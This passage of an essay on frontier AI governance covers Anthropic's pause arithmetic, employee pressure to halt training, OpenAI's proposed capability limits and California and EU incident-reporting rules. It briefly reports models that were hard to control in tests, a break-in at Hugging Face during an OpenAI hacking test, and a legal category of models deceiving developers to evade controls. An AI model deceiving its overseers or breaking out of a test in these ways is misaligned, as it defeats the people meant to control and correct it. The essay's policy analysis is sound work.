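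An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose Anthropic's first very powerful model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's would have a 20% chance, and the rival has a 40% chance of building one first. The total risk is 14%. If a pause halved Anthropic's risk to 5% but raised the rival's chance of being first to 70%, the total would rise to 15.5%. If the rival's chance rose only to 50%, the total would fall to 12.5%. The pause lowers the total risk as long as the rival's chance stays below 60%.

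So Anthropic could be right if its lead is short and its rivals are much more careless. Yudkowsky's bar similarly requires a two-year lead, because a project without one risks being overtaken if it waits. But an outsider can't check the numbers, and every company has an incentive to believe that its rivals are the careless ones. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of the old promise, which gave rivals reason to expect that at least one competitor would stop if they did.

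Anthropic has since strengthened outside review. Signal and Syntax (2026), a news briefing site, reports that an April 29 update gave the company's independent governance body a larger role in the policy. This makes a bad decision easier to notice, but it does not replace a commitment to stop.

### Who can stop the work

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, explained why stopping would be hard in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023). The plan in his title is to build a somewhat more capable model, keep it contained, and use it to help make the next one safe. It could require a company to leave a valuable product unreleased for months or years while competitors sell theirs. Arnold expected several difficulties:

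- Slow, careful work is annoying, and people constantly feel pressure to finish.
- Employees who don't believe in the danger will get around the safety procedures or follow them only on paper.
- It is hard to hire or train people who take the danger seriously, and harder still to get them into the habit of working slowly.

He had looked for lessons in high-reliability organizations in his earlier post, and in this one he considered whether a company's own staff would put up with them.

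By late 2026, many employees of AI developers seemed more worried than their employers' policies required. Axios reported on November 24 that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, some of which had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

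An AI company could give its engineers the kind of power that junior sailors have on an aircraft carrier, letting any of them suspend a training run until someone independent had reviewed the concern. The slowdown in reinforcement learning suggests that managers at both companies will stop some work when the evidence is bad enough. It does not show what would happen if employees wanted to stop and managers disagreed. The outside evaluators couldn't settle such a dispute, because they can publish a warning but can't halt a run.

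On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because the limits would apply to every company.

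They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that both had slowed down for safety that summer.

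The airlines also began their campaign to cut accidents before anyone had agreed on a measure, and it still achieved a great deal. But people can count crashes whatever the official measure is. If companies chose a poor measure of AI capability, their systems could pass a dangerous level without reaching any of the limits set to catch it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially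 greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how uncertain these boundaries are. It happened during a test and killed nobody, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified. The airlines' reporting programs avoid most such arguments by collecting small mistakes as well. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

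The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, which could well include an attack like the one in July, is five days. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, while California only requires large developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators.

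The laws do less for the other practices. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, but they can decide who owns the requirements. They must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes a change more like a recorded waiver, although nobody has to approve it. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires developers to regularly summarize the risks from models they use only internally.

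AI companies still hold most of the power to stop their own work. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a dangerous model or order it withdrawn from the market. Neither law clearly allows an official to halt the training of an unreleased model.
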